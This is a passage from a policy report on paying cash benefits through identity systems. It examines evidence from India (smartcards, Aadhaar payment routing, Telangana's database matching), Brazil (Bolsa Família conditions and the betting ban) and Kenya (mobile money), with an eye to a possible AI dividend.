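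The local agents seem to have improved collection while the fingerprints reduced theft. Once a village had an agent, collecting payments became quicker and more reliable for everyone, including people without a card, but leakage fell only for people who had enrolled. This explanation is less certain than the main results because people chose whether to enrol.

In the work scheme, the cards cost $4 million a year and cut leakage by $38.5 million. For pensions, they cost $2.3 million and cut leakage by $3.2 million, or about $1.40 for each dollar spent. An AI dividend would be more like the pensions, because it would pay a fixed sum to everyone on a list and officials could not invent extra days of work. The $1.40 is therefore probably the right figure to use when citing Andhra Pradesh in favour of fingerprinting dividend recipients, and the return should be lower where little money goes missing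 to begin with.

### People without a card still got paid

Andhra Pradesh never required a smartcard for payment during the trial. It tried to make the cards convenient enough that people would want them. If a cardholder's fingerprint would not scan, the agent could take the print on paper, or a trusted local official could vouch for them. The state had already piloted the cards for four years in other districts. It also paid the banks a 2% commission on the money they delivered, so they earned more when more people got paid.

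Jharkhand's compulsory rollout was faster and more impressive as an IT project, but some families there lost their rations because they had no linked ID number. In Andhra Pradesh, such families would have kept collecting their money.

This comparison is persuasive, but the lottery did not test it. The trial compared the old system with a package of cards, village agents, overrides and slow introduction, not voluntary cards with compulsory ones. The claim that voluntary use protected people is therefore the researchers' judgement about why the trial went well.

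Later evidence suggests that overrides can also work with Aadhaar. A 2018–19 survey covered 556 recipients in Andhra Pradesh's Krishna district, where village officials could approve a payment if the technology failed. Two percent said they had lost rations because of such a failure, and the problems were usually short-lived. The changeover temporarily stopped 5% of pensions. Krishna is the state's richest district, so poorer places might do worse.

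Other obstacles often exclude more people than Aadhaar does. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a large national survey from 2019 in which Aadhaar problems had kept 0.5% of people from their pensions, while other problems had kept 5.7% from theirs. For the work scheme, the figures were 1% and 31%. A government could therefore fix every fingerprint failure and still not pay many of the people it owes. Even so, a 2% exclusion rate in a country of India's size would affect more than 20 million people.

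By 2013 the state's leaders were hearing mostly bad things about the smartcards from local officials, some of whom had lost income because the cards reduced theft. These officials couldn't openly complain about the lost income, so they passed on stories of broken machines and inconvenienced villagers. The government almost cancelled the programme, but changed its mind after seeing what recipients had told the researchers. In Jharkhand, officials made the opposite mistake and dismissed true reports of exclusion as exaggeration by activists.

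### How an Aadhaar number finds a bank account

Andhra Pradesh opened a new account with each card, so it knew where to send the money. The national system, which India calls direct benefit transfer, can start with only an Aadhaar number. Suppose a pension department owes someone Rs 500:

1. The department sends its own bank a list of Aadhaar numbers and amounts, with no account numbers.
2. That bank passes the list to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs the country's shared payment networks.
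3. NPCI looks up each Aadhaar number in a table called the mapper, which names one bank for each person.
4. NPCI sends the Rs 500 to that bank.
5. The bank searches its own records for the account linked to the Aadhaar number and credits it.

The system is convenient for people who change banks, because they don't have to tell every benefit office. But the mapper lists only one bank per person, even if that person has linked several accounts to Aadhaar for other reasons. When a new bank submits the person's Aadhaar number, it replaces the old bank in the mapper and receives all later payments. In 2017 a bank could do this without the customer realising. The pension department would not notice either, because it never had an account number to compare.

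Bharti Airtel, one of India's largest phone companies, also owned a payments bank, which can take small deposits but cannot lend. The government had told phone companies to verify every mobile number against Aadhaar, so millions of Airtel customers gave their fingerprints to keep their phones working. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, alleged that Airtel had used the same check to open bank accounts for some of them. Business Today's *Airtel Payments Bank Fined for Aadhaar Misuse* (2017) describes accounts "opened and force-seeded with Aadhaar" without informed consent. The mapper then listed Airtel's bank for these customers, so their cooking-gas subsidies went there.

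Reports differed widely on how much money and how many customers were involved. Early on, The Wire reported Rs 470 million and 2.3 million customers, or about Rs 204 each. Zee Business' *Aadhaar issue* cited a UIDAI official who put the figures at Rs 1.67 billion and 4.7 million customers, about Rs 355 each. Firstpost's *Bharti Airtel tells NPCI* (2017) reported that the company then offered to return Rs 1.9 billion (about $30 million) that had gone to 3.1 million subscribers, or Rs 613 each. These figures can't all describe the same set of payments, because the largest sum doesn't match the largest number of people. The Rs 1.9 billion is the most reliable total because Airtel itself offered to return that amount.

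UIDAI fined the bank Rs 25 million, about 1.3% of the diverted money, and suspended Airtel's licence to run Aadhaar checks. The suspension probably hurt Airtel more, because the phone company needed those checks to keep its customers. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, had sent inspectors in November 2017 and found breaches of its rules on identifying customers. It later imposed its own penalty. The Wire's *Aadhaar Mess* also blames the government, UIDAI and NPCI, fairly, because they built and ran a system that let a company redirect public money by claiming someone as its customer.

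The subsidies had reached accounts in the right people's names, so the government's payment records would have shown nothing wrong. No fingerprint check had failed, and nobody had impersonated anyone.

Firstpost's *Airtel-LPG subsidy row* (2017) reports that on 19 December 2017 UIDAI told banks to get a person's explicit consent before changing the account that receives their benefits. This addresses the most obvious problem, but customers who go to a phone counter to keep their number working may still agree to a bank account in the small print. Companies would have a stronger incentive to redirect payments from an AI dividend, because a bank or phone wallet that became the default destination for even 1% of a $350 billion annual payment would take in $3.5 billion of deposits a year.

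### What a fall in spending can mean

Andhra Pradesh spent as much after introducing smartcards as before, so anyone looking only at the budget would have missed the fall in theft. Indian officials have more often made the opposite mistake, counting any fall in spending as theft prevented. A 2016–17 report on Aadhaar repeated government claims to have saved $2.1 billion on food by removing 23 million duplicate entries, and $3.9 billion on cooking gas by removing 35 million. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that it is hard to know how many of the removed entries belonged to real people without data from households.

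Suppose a scheme pays Rs 1,000 a month for each of the 100 names on its list. Ninety names belong to entitled people, and a corrupt official collects the money for the ten fake ones.

| | Government spends | Entitled people receive | Official steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Rs 100,000 | Rs 90,000 | Rs 10,000 |
| Remove ten fake names | Rs 90,000 | Rs 90,000 | Rs 0 |
| Remove five fake and five real names | Rs 90,000 | Rs 85,000 | Rs 5,000 |
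| Remove ten real names | Rs 90,000 | Rs 80,000 | Rs 10,000 |
| Replace ten fake names with ten entitled people who were left out | Rs 100,000 | Rs 100,000 | Rs 0 |

Removing any ten names saves Rs 10,000. If all ten belong to real people, the government reports the same saving as if it had ended the theft, but ten people lose their income and the official keeps stealing. The last row shows the best outcome for people who are owed money, and it saves nothing. Someone has to ask people what they received to tell the rows apart.

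*Curbing Leakage in Public Programs* (Barnwal, 2024) used black-market prices as a second measure of theft from India's cooking-gas subsidy. Households in 2013–14 paid about 60% less for gas than businesses did, so a dealer could buy cylinders in the names of fake households and sell them to restaurants. Under a policy that began in 2013, households paid the unsubsidised price when they bought a cylinder, and the government sent the subsidy to a verified person's bank account, which a fake household did not have.

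The government introduced the policy in six phases across 89 districts and then unexpectedly cancelled it, which let Barnwal compare districts as the policy started and ended. Household gas purchases fell by 11–14% under the policy and recovered after it ended. That fall alone could mean that dealers stopped buying gas for fake households, or that real families bought less because they couldn't pay the full price up front.

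Black-market prices suggest that the policy had reduced illegal diversion, and not only purchases by real families. When the policy ended, the black-market price of gas fell by 13–19%, which suggests that diverted gas had been scarce and became plentiful again. If only real families had cut back, illegal traders would have had as much gas to sell under the policy as before. Businesses' legal purchases fell by 9% when the policy ended, as expected if some of them went back to buying illegally. The earlier fall in household purchases under the policy had also come mostly from the biggest buyers, which fits fake accounts better than struggling families.

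This is good evidence that theft fell, but it can't show that less theft explains the whole fall in purchases. Muralidharan and colleagues, who find the study compelling, note that some households that bought little gas may have lost out. The results also may not hold for poorer users. Barnwal's summary of the research explains that in 2013–14 gas was mainly a fuel for middle- and upper-income households. They could more easily pay in full and wait for a refund. India has since given gas connections to tens of millions of poorer families.

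The study also casts some doubt on the official savings. The gas subsidy cost $8 billion in 2013–14, and 11–14% of that is about $0.9–1.1 billion a year. The government claimed savings of $3.9 billion after about two years of the national version of the policy, which is about $2 billion a year, or roughly twice as much. World oil prices had more than halved in the meantime, which should have reduced the saving on each cylinder. The 89 districts may not have been typical of the country, but the gap is large.

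### Telangana's database matching

A fingerprint can confirm a person's identity but not their eligibility for welfare. Telangana, which split from Andhra Pradesh in 2014, denies subsidised food to families that have a car, a regular job, a business or an income above a set limit. Officials used to check this by visiting families. In 2016 the state began using Samagra Vedika, software that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Posidex Technologies, a private company, had built it that year for the Hyderabad police to profile people of interest. By 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it.

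The databases have no common ID number, so the software has to use names, addresses and dates of birth to work out which records belong to the same person. In the general method described by Amnesty International (2024), the software first cleans the records and sorts them into groups that could plausibly match, since comparing every record with every other would take too long. It then scores how alike each pair is, using a model trained to recognise matches, and combines matching records into one profile.

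Inconsistent spelling makes it difficult to match records. One clerk may write "Murali" and another "Muralee", so a program that required exact matches would miss many records that belong to the same person. A program that accepts looser matches wrongly links more records of different people. One such program linked the records of Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller in Hyderabad, to those of Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

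Syed Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, told reporters the family's story for an Al Jazeera investigation, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). The state cancelled the family's food card in 2016 and refused to renew it in 2021 because of a car they did not own. With a charity's help, Bee traced the registration number to the real owner. Officials accepted that the software had made a mistake but then said the family earned too much, which the reporters found was untrue. By January 2024, Bee had gone more than seven years without rations. The family had been entitled to up to 12 kg of rice a month at Rs 1 a kilo instead of Rs 40, so the error could cost them Rs 468 a month.

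Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards. The software did not cause all of these cancellations, since the state only began using it for food in 2016. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to re-verify the cancelled cards in person, after hearing that families had been given no chance to object, according to The News Minute. The state received 491,899 applications for a re-check. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

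That 7.5% is a rough guide to the error rate at best. The 15,471 approvals are under 1% of all the cancelled cards, but most families had not applied and most applications were still pending. If 7.5% of all the applications deserved approval, about 37,000 families had wrongly lost their cards. If 7.5% of all the cancellations were wrong, the number would be about 140,000. That higher figure is probably too high if families with a good case were more likely to apply. But it could also be too low, because many families never received a notice and the officials doing the re-checks often accepted the software's result, as they did at first with Bee.

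Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in charge of the state's IT department, told South First, a news site, that the software filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications and that Al Jazeera had found only one genuine applicant who had lost out. The 95% figure doesn't show how many eligible people the software also filtered out, and the claim of a single wrongly excluded applicant is hard to reconcile with 15,471 approvals by Ranjan's own government. The state has also said that it linked a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, which could still mean nearly 93,000 of 1.86 million families, and that it had corrected most of those errors.

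Outsiders have not been able to measure the errors directly. Telangana refused to release the software's code because it belonged to the company, and Amnesty International abandoned an audit because it could not get access. Officials had to give reasons and evidence to overrule the software, while agreeing with it took no effort. David Nolan, an Amnesty researcher, told the reporters that a state that has paid for such a system also has to find enough fraud to justify the cost, and looser matching finds more.

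If a dividend were paid to everyone, officials would not need to check who owns a car, which is a strong practical argument for universal payment. But they would still have to stop paying people who had died. If the death register and the payment list shared no ID number, officials would need the same kind of software to work out whether the Syed Ali who died was the Syed Ali on the list.

### The 2026 rule for cooking gas

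Since 1 October 2026, households across India have had to pass a one-time Aadhaar fingerprint or face check to keep buying cooking gas at the subsidised price. IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026) reports that the petroleum ministry wants to remove duplicate connections and stop household cylinders from going to businesses. The subsidy was worth about Rs 210 a cylinder in September, so a family that uses one cylinder every two months would lose about Rs 105 a month without it.

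The rule is less demanding than Jharkhand's. People can authenticate at home through the person who delivers the cylinder, at a showroom, or with a phone app that scans their face, and they need to succeed only once, not every month. The gas companies had been reminding customers since October 2023 and moved the deadline several times. The Hitavada's *Final call for LPG e-KYC; Deadline ends today* (2026) describes an extension from 16 to 23 August to ease long queues, and Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG e-KYC Deadline* (2026) reports another to 31 August.

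People who don't want to authenticate can still buy gas if they register that choice, but only at the market price, in smaller cylinders and where stocks allow. This override covers the gas but not the subsidy, so it does little for a poor family that is willing to authenticate but can't. In *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, Burt (2026) questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains on these terms.

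By 19 September, 274 million customers had authenticated, almost 90% of the total, leaving at least 30 million who had not. Some of these are surely fake or duplicate connections. Others may be families who buy gas so rarely that they missed the messages, or widows whose connection is still in a dead husband's name. The count predates the rule, so it can't show how many people have lost the subsidy since.

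If all 30 million stopped receiving the subsidy, and each had been buying six cylinders a year, the saving would be about Rs 38 billion a year. It would be the same whether the cylinders had gone to restaurants or to poor families. A rise in the black-market price of gas since October would suggest that the rule had stopped some diversion. Finding out how many families had gone back to cooking on firewood would take a survey of the people who never authenticated.

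## Brazil: conditional benefits, a national registry and instant payments

India's schemes require recipients to prove who they are, and Brazil's Bolsa Família also requires poor families to send their children to school and take them to clinics. It can stop paying families that repeatedly fail to do so. The programme reached 20.5 million families in February 2025, according to *Informe Bolsa Família nº 74*, a notice from the social development ministry (MDS). Those families had 53.9 million members, about a quarter of the population.

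### From the registry to the phone

Suppose a mother of two in a small town loses her job. She goes to a municipal office, where a worker enters her household in Cadastro Único, the national registry of low-income families. The entry lists who lives in the home and what each person earns. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.064, de 17 de junho de 2024* (2024) also requires municipalities to look for poor families and keep their records current.

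The mother's CPF, an 11-digit taxpayer number that banks and phone companies also ask for, links her entry to other government records. Since January 2024, an irregular CPF in the tax agency's database has been grounds for blocking a family's benefit. MDS's *Quadros-resumo das ações de administração de benefícios do Programa Bolsa Família* specifies that only federal managers can impose or lift this block, and that the family cannot withdraw any waiting payments during it. Municipalities handle many other blocks through a federal computer system, according to the local news site Itabira Online. But a social worker who knows the mother and can see that a CPF block is a mistake cannot release her money.

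The state-owned bank Caixa makes the payments on dates set by the last digit of each recipient's social number. Recipients can withdraw cash with a card or use Caixa Tem, an app that shows each payment's date and amount and gives access to a digital savings account. From 2023 the basic benefit was R$600 a month per family, with R$150 more for each child under seven. A Supreme Court justice upheld an increase in September 2026, as reported in Justiça em Foco's *Ministro Gilmar Mendes valida reajuste do Bolsa Família* (2026).

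The mother can then spend the money through Pix, and each transfer leaves a record tied to her CPF. The welfare registry uses the same number, so officials can match the records to find out how recipients spend their money, as the central bank did in 2024.

### Emergency payments in 2020

During the pandemic, Brazil had to make these parts work together quickly. In April 2020 it created an emergency payment of R$600 a month, or R$1,200 for single mothers. The first transfers went out a week after the law was signed. By mid-May about 50 million people had received money. Around 68 million, almost a third of the population, received at least one payment that year.

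Bolsa Família recipients and eligible people already in Cadastro Único did not have to apply. Everyone else had to apply through an app or website, and these applicants made up more than half of those eventually paid. Many were street vendors, cleaners and drivers who had earned too much to be in the registry until their work disappeared. Caixa opened digital accounts for people without bank accounts, so they didn't need to visit a branch. Pix did not start until that November.

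The application required a valid CPF. Some people had numbers that the tax agency treated as irregular because they had missed an election, and others had a name or birth date that differed between databases. People queued outside tax offices during the pandemic to correct these records. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in mid-April, but a higher court restored it within days.

Applicants also needed a mobile number to receive a confirmation code. This seriously hindered people without a phone and, to a lesser extent, those who shared one or could not afford data. Post offices began helping people apply in June, two months after the first payments. Officials could count rejected applications but had no record of people who tried and failed to submit one.

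The government also paid many people who weren't entitled to the money. Federal auditors found more than 73,000 members of the armed forces among the early recipients, even though they were on the state's own payroll. Paying first and checking later was still sensible, because a street vendor with no income in April couldn't wait until June for money to buy food, and the government could recover payments from soldiers afterwards.

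### Four steps to losing the benefit

In normal times, families have to meet conditions to keep Bolsa Família. Children aged four and five must attend at least 60% of school days, and those aged six to 18 who have not finished school must attend at least 75%. Young children must have vaccinations and growth checks, and pregnant women must have prenatal care. Checking compliance takes a lot of work. In the north-eastern state of Ceará alone, officials had to track the attendance of 1.13 million pupils and the vaccinations and nutrition of 560,621 children in November 2025, according to the Governo do Ceará's *Bolsa Família em Ação* (2025).

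A family that breaks the conditions repeatedly goes through four steps:

1. A warning, which does not affect the money.
2. A block, which delays a payment that the family can collect later.
3. A suspension, during which the family loses its payments for good.
4. Cancellation, which removes the family from the programme.

MDS's *Informe Bolsa Família nº 94* explains that a family reaches the last step only after it has spent 12 consecutive months in the suspension phase, received help from social workers, and then broken a condition again. Families can appeal against a sanction at any step. Social services can also have further sanctions paused while they work with a family, according to MDS's *Informe Bolsa Família nº 105*.

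The sanctions arrive months after the absences that cause them. According to MDS's *Informe Bolsa Família nº 108* (2026), school attendance in October and November 2025 affected payments in March 2026, and appeals had to be recorded and decided by 23 April. A 15-year-old who missed six of October's 20 school days, for example, would have 70% attendance, which is below the limit. By March the pupil might have been back in class for months, but the family could still lose money. The delay also makes it harder for parents to connect the sanction with its cause.

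An attendance record does not show whether a family refused to cooperate or was in trouble. A 15-year-old might have skipped school to see friends, or stayed home with a sick brother because their mother would have lost her job if she had missed work. The programme tries to separate these cases by sanctioning only unjustified absences, but someone has to tell the school the reason, and the school has to record it. A parent whose child is working illegally, or who is hiding violence at home, has good reason to say nothing. The families in the worst trouble may therefore be among the least likely to get an absence excused.

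Brazil's rules treat repeated breaches of the benefit conditions partly as a sign of hardship, since they require social workers to help a family before its benefit is cancelled. This is humane, but a suspended family has to manage without the money while it waits for the help to work. Only household visits like those in Jharkhand could show how often hardship caused the breaches.

Local officials can also make the conditions feel more threatening than the written rules do. In February 2026 the town of Medianeira planned a meeting between Bolsa Família recipients and a public prosecutor, aimed especially at families that had broken the conditions. According to the Prefeitura de Medianeira's *Ata 01.2026* (2026), the purpose was to answer questions about the programme. The meeting may well have been helpful, but a parent whose child has missed too much school might feel threatened by an invitation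 to meet a prosecutor.

Rangel, in *Nota de Política Pública*, reviews research from Brazil and the rest of Latin America and finds that it broadly agrees that conditional benefit programmes raise school enrolment, increase preventive health care and reduce child labour. But families receive money as well as conditions, so a family might keep a child in school because it fears a sanction or because it can now afford shoes and bus fares. Separating the two effects takes an experiment that gives some people the same money without the conditions.

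### What conditions added in Malawi

Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011), in *Cash or Condition?*, ran such an experiment in Malawi's Zomba district. They surveyed 3,796 unmarried girls and young women aged 13 to 22. The main comparison covers the 2,284 who were in school at the start. A lottery by neighbourhood or village decided whether girls were offered cash only if they attended school regularly, cash with no conditions, or nothing.

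A further lottery set each girl's own payment at between $1 and $5 a month, and her parents received a separate sum. The conditional programme also paid school fees, so the researchers added the value of those fees to the unconditional payments. Both groups were therefore offered the same amount, and the main difference between them was the attendance rule. The researchers also collected data from schools, so they did not have to rely on girls' own accounts of their attendance.

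After two years, both kinds of payment had reduced dropout among girls, but the effect of unconditional cash was 43% as large as that of conditional cash. Girls in the conditional programme also did better on an English reading test. This is good evidence that the attendance rule had an effect beyond that of the money.

Unconditional cash, however, reduced marriage and pregnancy substantially more than conditional cash did. Girls offered unconditional cash were 44% less likely to have married and 27% less likely to have become pregnant than girls offered nothing. Baird and colleagues found that the whole difference between the conditional and unconditional groups came from girls who had dropped out of school. These girls lost their payments under the conditional programme but kept them under the unconditional one, and the money seems to have let them put off marriage.

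The comparison among dropouts is a little less reliable than the overall result, because the attendance rule also affected who dropped out. A girl who left school even though it meant losing the money may have been in a more difficult position than one who lost nothing by leaving. The difference in marriage and pregnancy between the two full groups does not have this problem, because the lottery decided which programme each girl was offered.

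So the condition helped girls who could be persuaded to stay in school, but took money away from girls who left anyway. Someone who cares mainly about schooling should prefer the condition, but wanting the money to protect girls in the worst position is a strong reason to prefer unconditional cash.

Brazil's conditions probably do less of both, because a family gets a warning and a recoverable delay before it loses any money. That makes the threat weaker, but it also means fewer children go without. The Malawian results also concern teenage girls in one poor district, and money may affect early marriage differently elsewhere. A conditional AI dividend would still involve the same basic trade-off. Requiring a training course might get more people trained, but some of those who failed to finish it, and so lost the money, would be among the people who needed it most.

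### R$3 billion in bets

Brazil legalised online sports betting in 2018, and Pix later made it easy to send money to a betting site at any hour. In September 2024, the central bank published an estimate of the market at a senator's request. About 24 million people had sent at least one Pix transfer to a betting firm between January and August. *Duas ações no STF buscam derrubar sites de apostas online*, from the news site Congresso em Foco, reports that 5 million people from Bolsa Família households sent R$3 billion in August, and that heads of families made up 70% of these bettors and sent R$2 billion of the money.

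The R$3 billion figure understandably caused alarm, since it was equal to about a fifth of what Bolsa Família paid out that month. However, it is the total sent to betting firms before subtracting winnings. The central bank estimated that firms kept about 15% of what they received and paid the rest to winners. If that rate also applied to Bolsa Família households, they lost about R$450 million, or 3% of the benefits. Some of the money they sent could also have been earlier winnings that they bet again.

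The 5 million bettors sent R$3 billion, an average of R$600 each, which implies an average loss of about R$90 at the 15% rate. The central bank put the median sent at only R$100, so half of these bettors lost perhaps R$15 or less. A much smaller number must have sent very large sums, and the damage to their families could be far worse than the average suggests.

The estimate is also uncertain. A central bank representative told a Federal Senate hearing that the rules for the betting industry were not yet fully in force in August 2024 and that many of the firms were not based in Brazil. This would have made it harder to identify which transfers were bets. *Apostas online* (Werlang, 2024) questions the bank's figures and argues for regulation instead of a ban, because millions of people evidently want to bet.

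One response came on 30 September 2024, when prosecutors attached to the federal audit court asked it to suspend the benefits of people who gambled, as reported in Congresso em Foco's *MP de Contas sugere cortar Bolsa Família de quem aposta com recurso*. Children whose parents had already gambled away some of the family's food money would then have lost the benefit as well.

The Supreme Court restricted the betting instead. In November, Justice Luiz Fux ordered the government to stop people from using Bolsa Família and similar benefits to bet. He reasoned that existing rules gave families "insufficient protection" and that the harm was immediate, according to Congresso em Foco's *Fux determina que governo impeça o uso de benefícios sociais em apostas*. The full court unanimously upheld the order on 14 November (Cavalcante, 2024).

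Correio Braziliense (2024) reported that the government supported the aim but appealed in December, citing technical barriers. One difficulty is that money from different sources mixes in an account. If a cleaner receives R$1,000 in wages and R$600 from Bolsa Família, then sends R$50 to a betting site, nobody can tell which source the R$50 came from. The government solved this by barring recipients from betting at all, even with their wages. The restriction operates at the betting site rather than through a payment card that refuses certain purchases.

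### How the betting ban works

Under rules issued on 30 September 2025, licensed betting firms must send each customer's CPF to a government system, which returns "barred" or "not barred". Firms make this check when someone registers, at the first login of each day, and for all customers at least every 15 days, according to Particle.news' *Brazil Mandates CPF Checks to Bar Social-Benefit Recipients From Online Bets*. They must also use facial recognition to stop people from betting under someone else's CPF.

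According to Particle.news' *Fux Halts Account Closures for Social‑Benefit Users on Betting Sites*, Fux temporarily stopped firms from closing existing accounts in December 2025 but kept the ban on new ones. Closures had resumed by August 2026. Crítica's *Mais de 3 milhões com benefícios federais são bloqueados em bets* (2026) reports that firms have three days to close a barred person's account and return the balance. By then, more than 3 million people had been refused an account or had one closed. They face no other penalty and keep their benefits.

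The ban covers all 27 million recipients of Bolsa Família and of the BPC, a monthly benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo bloqueou acesso a bets de 2,8 milhões de beneficiários do BPC* (2026). Since Bolsa Família alone supports 53.9 million people, the ban seems to apply only to the person who receives the payment rather than to every adult in the home. If so, a husband could keep betting while his wife, who collects the benefit, could not. In the 2024 estimate, people other than heads of families sent a third of the money.

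The best argument for the ban is that gambling can be addictive, and children suffer when a parent loses the grocery money. Taxpayers also fund the benefit for a purpose other than betting. Brazil's ban is milder than a sanction because it stops recipients from spending money on betting but doesn't reduce their benefit.

The main objection is that the state monitors only poor people's bets. Of the 24 million bettors in the central bank's estimate, about 19 million were not from Bolsa Família households. A recipient is barred from betting even R$10 on a football match, although a dentist can gamble away the family's savings. If the aim is to protect children from a parent's losses, the dentist's children have the same claim to protection. Limiting all customers' losses would protect both families without anyone needing to know who receives welfare.

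Privacy is a lesser but real concern. The finance ministry (Ministério da Fazenda, 2026) notes that firms never receive the list of recipients and see only the one-word reply. Still, a firm that gets the reply "barred" learns something sensitive about that customer. A Crítica reports that the list now also includes people in a student-loan scheme and in debt-relief programmes. This makes the reply less revealing about any one person but extends the monitoring to more people.

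It isn't yet clear whether the ban reduces gambling losses. The 3 million blocked accounts show that the check works on licensed sites, but unlicensed sites don't run it. The ministry had blocked 41,000 unlicensed sites by May 2026, which suggests that people have had many other places to gamble. Someone who moves to an illegal site loses the protections of a licensed one and is no longer counted in the official figures. In April the ministry signed an agreement with Ipea, a government research institute, that will allow studies of the market and its effects.

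Brazil also has a voluntary alternative, a government website where any citizen can block their own CPF from every licensed betting site at once. This respects people's choices and covers rich and poor alike, but it depends on people recognising that they have a problem, which many heavy gamblers do not. A ban tied to an AI dividend paid to everyone would avoid singling out the poor, but it would also give the government a reason to check the whole population's spending.

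### The new biometric requirement

Brazil is now adding biometric checks to a system that had relied mainly on the CPF. Congress approved the requirement in December 2024 as part of a package of spending cuts. In November 2025 the government said that 84% of the 68 million people receiving the main social benefits already had fingerprints or a facial image in an official database, such as the voter register (Correio da Manhã, 2025). The other 16%, almost 11 million people, did not.

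According to Sumsub (2026), a company that sells identity checks, people without biometric records originally had until 30 April 2026 to get the new national identity card, but an ordinance published that day extended the deadline to 31 December. The card uses the CPF as its number. People whose biometrics are already on file have until January 2028, as reported in Biometric Update's *Brazil reveals timeline for mandatory biometrics registration, CIN card issuance*. In October, DOL's *INSS terá novas regras de biometria a partir de 2027; confira* (2026) still gave 2027 as the start of the card requirement for benefits from the social security agency, INSS.

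Preventing fraud is one official reason for linking benefits to biometrics. Another, according to minutes published by Brazil's federal government, is to spread the new card and build up the national biometric database. Poor families would thus have to enrol first in a system meant for everyone, and would risk their income if they couldn't. Wealthier people have much less to lose for now if they put off getting the card.

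Brazil has a safeguard that Jharkhand lacked when it cancelled unlinked ration cards. The management ministry's ordinance, MGI (2025), allows exemptions where the state has not made it possible for people to register. How much this helps will depend on whether officials apply the exemptions automatically or expect people to ask for them. In a second stage, the government plans to prioritise biometric checks when it releases payments, according to MDS's *Informe Bolsa Família nº 116*. Brazil would then also face the risk of failed scans when people collect their benefits.

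The same 2024 law also required officials, before granting benefits, to conduct home interviews with people who live alone, but many municipalities did not have enough staff to make the visits. The requirement addressed a real problem. Registrations of one-person households had surged in 2022, when the programme paid every family the same minimum regardless of size, so a couple could receive R$600 together or R$1,200 by claiming to live apart.

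Under a 2026 court settlement between public defenders and the government, new applicants who live alone don't need a home interview until July 2027 (O Popular, *Governo muda regra do BPC e do Bolsa Família para famílias unipessoais*). Until then, nobody can lose Bolsa Família for lack of a visit either (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Pente-fino de Bolsa Família e BPC fica para depois das eleições*). The settlement protects people from the consequences of the state's failure to make the visits. Machado da Costa also reports that the review had covered 3.3 million registrations and would now come after the October election.

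Neither the settlement nor a fingerprint would help some of the people hardest to enrol. Correio da Manhã's *Correio Jurídico* (2026) reports that people at a legal aid event in Santo André, near São Paulo, had been unable to join Cadastro Único because they did not know their date of birth.

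## Mobile money in Kenya and Togo: reaching people by phone

Many Kenyans use a phone number the way people in India and Brazil use a bank account. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, cite an estimate that 96% of Kenyan households had a mobile money account by 2014, usually with M-Pesa. In the two poor rural counties where they ran a trial, 86% of households had a phone but only 13% had a bank account. A dividend sent to phones could reach many people without bank accounts. During the pandemic, Togo also used phone records to decide whom to pay.

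### From SIM card to cash

Suppose a widow in a Kenyan village is due a dividend of Sh2,000 a month, or about $15. She first needs a SIM card, which the seller registers under her national ID. Safaricom can then open an M-Pesa wallet in her name. The wallet is a balance on Safaricom's books, and she uses a PIN and a basic phone to control it. The payer gives Safaricom a list of phone numbers and amounts, Safaricom credits each wallet, and the widow gets a text message.

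To withdraw cash, she visits an agent, usually a shopkeeper who keeps both cash and an M-Pesa balance. She shows her ID, then enters the agent's number, the amount and her PIN. Safaricom moves the money from her wallet to the agent's, and the agent hands her the cash. Safaricom charges the same fee across a band of amounts, so the fee takes up a larger share of small withdrawals. A fee of Sh30, for example, would be 1.5% of Sh2,000 but 6% of Sh500.

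Recipients don't have to scan a finger, which avoids one of Jharkhand's problems, but they can still be excluded at other points. An adult without a national ID card can't register a SIM in their own name, and Kenya's attempt to give everyone a new biometric number, Huduma Namba, met setbacks in court. Someone without a card can borrow a relative's SIM, but the relative then controls the PIN and can keep the money.

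Nigeria's cash transfer programme has had a similar problem on a larger scale. It has reached 5 million households but has struggled to reach the poorest, who often lack the digital ID and bank account numbers it requires, according to Brookings' *Digital infrastructure priorities for scaling cash transfers toward ending extreme poverty*. One workaround is to relax the identity checks for these recipients, at the risk that some people register twice.

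Owning a phone matters too. If a household has three adults but only one phone, two of them depend on the phone's owner to collect their money. Distance to an agent is another obstacle. In 2014 the median distance from the Kenyan trial villages to an M-Pesa agent was 3 km. The number of agents has grown a lot since, but even a short walk can be too far for someone with a severe disability.

### The basic income trial

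The trial tested three ways of paying people by mobile money. GiveDirectly, a non-profit that sends cash to people in poverty, made the payments, and the researchers chose at random which of 295 villages got which kind:

- In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day, paid monthly for 12 years.
- In 80 villages, every adult got the same monthly payments for two years.
- In 71 villages, every adult got about $500 at once.
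- The other 100 villages got nothing.

Payments began in the first half of 2018 and covered about 23,000 adults. Each adult was entitled to separate payments, so a woman who left her partner could keep receiving hers. M-Pesa's transaction limits forced GiveDirectly to split the $500 into two transfers, two months apart. A large yearly dividend could run into similar limits.

The main results come from surveys in late 2019 and early 2020, when adults in all three groups had received roughly the same amount. Only the 12-year group expected much more to come, so any difference between the two monthly groups should come mostly from expecting future payments.

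Villages promised 12 years of payments had 25% more businesses outside farming, and the net revenue of all their businesses rose by slightly more than half. People worked about as many hours as before, but moved from paid farm work to working for themselves. They also ate more protein and were less depressed. Two years of payments had smaller effects on business.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest this is because starting a business takes a lump sum, and saving up for it makes more sense if the income will continue. People in the 12-year group put much more money into savings clubs, whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the whole pot. If this explanation is right, part of a dividend's value depends on people believing it will continue. A dividend that Congress had to approve each year might not give them that confidence.

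Nick Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, has said the lump sum beat the short-term monthly payments on basically every indicator, including health. The paper supports this for business outcomes but not for several others.

| Outcome | Lump sum compared with two years of monthly payments |
|---|---|
| Number of businesses and their revenue | Clearly higher |
| Net revenue of businesses | Higher, but the gap could be chance |
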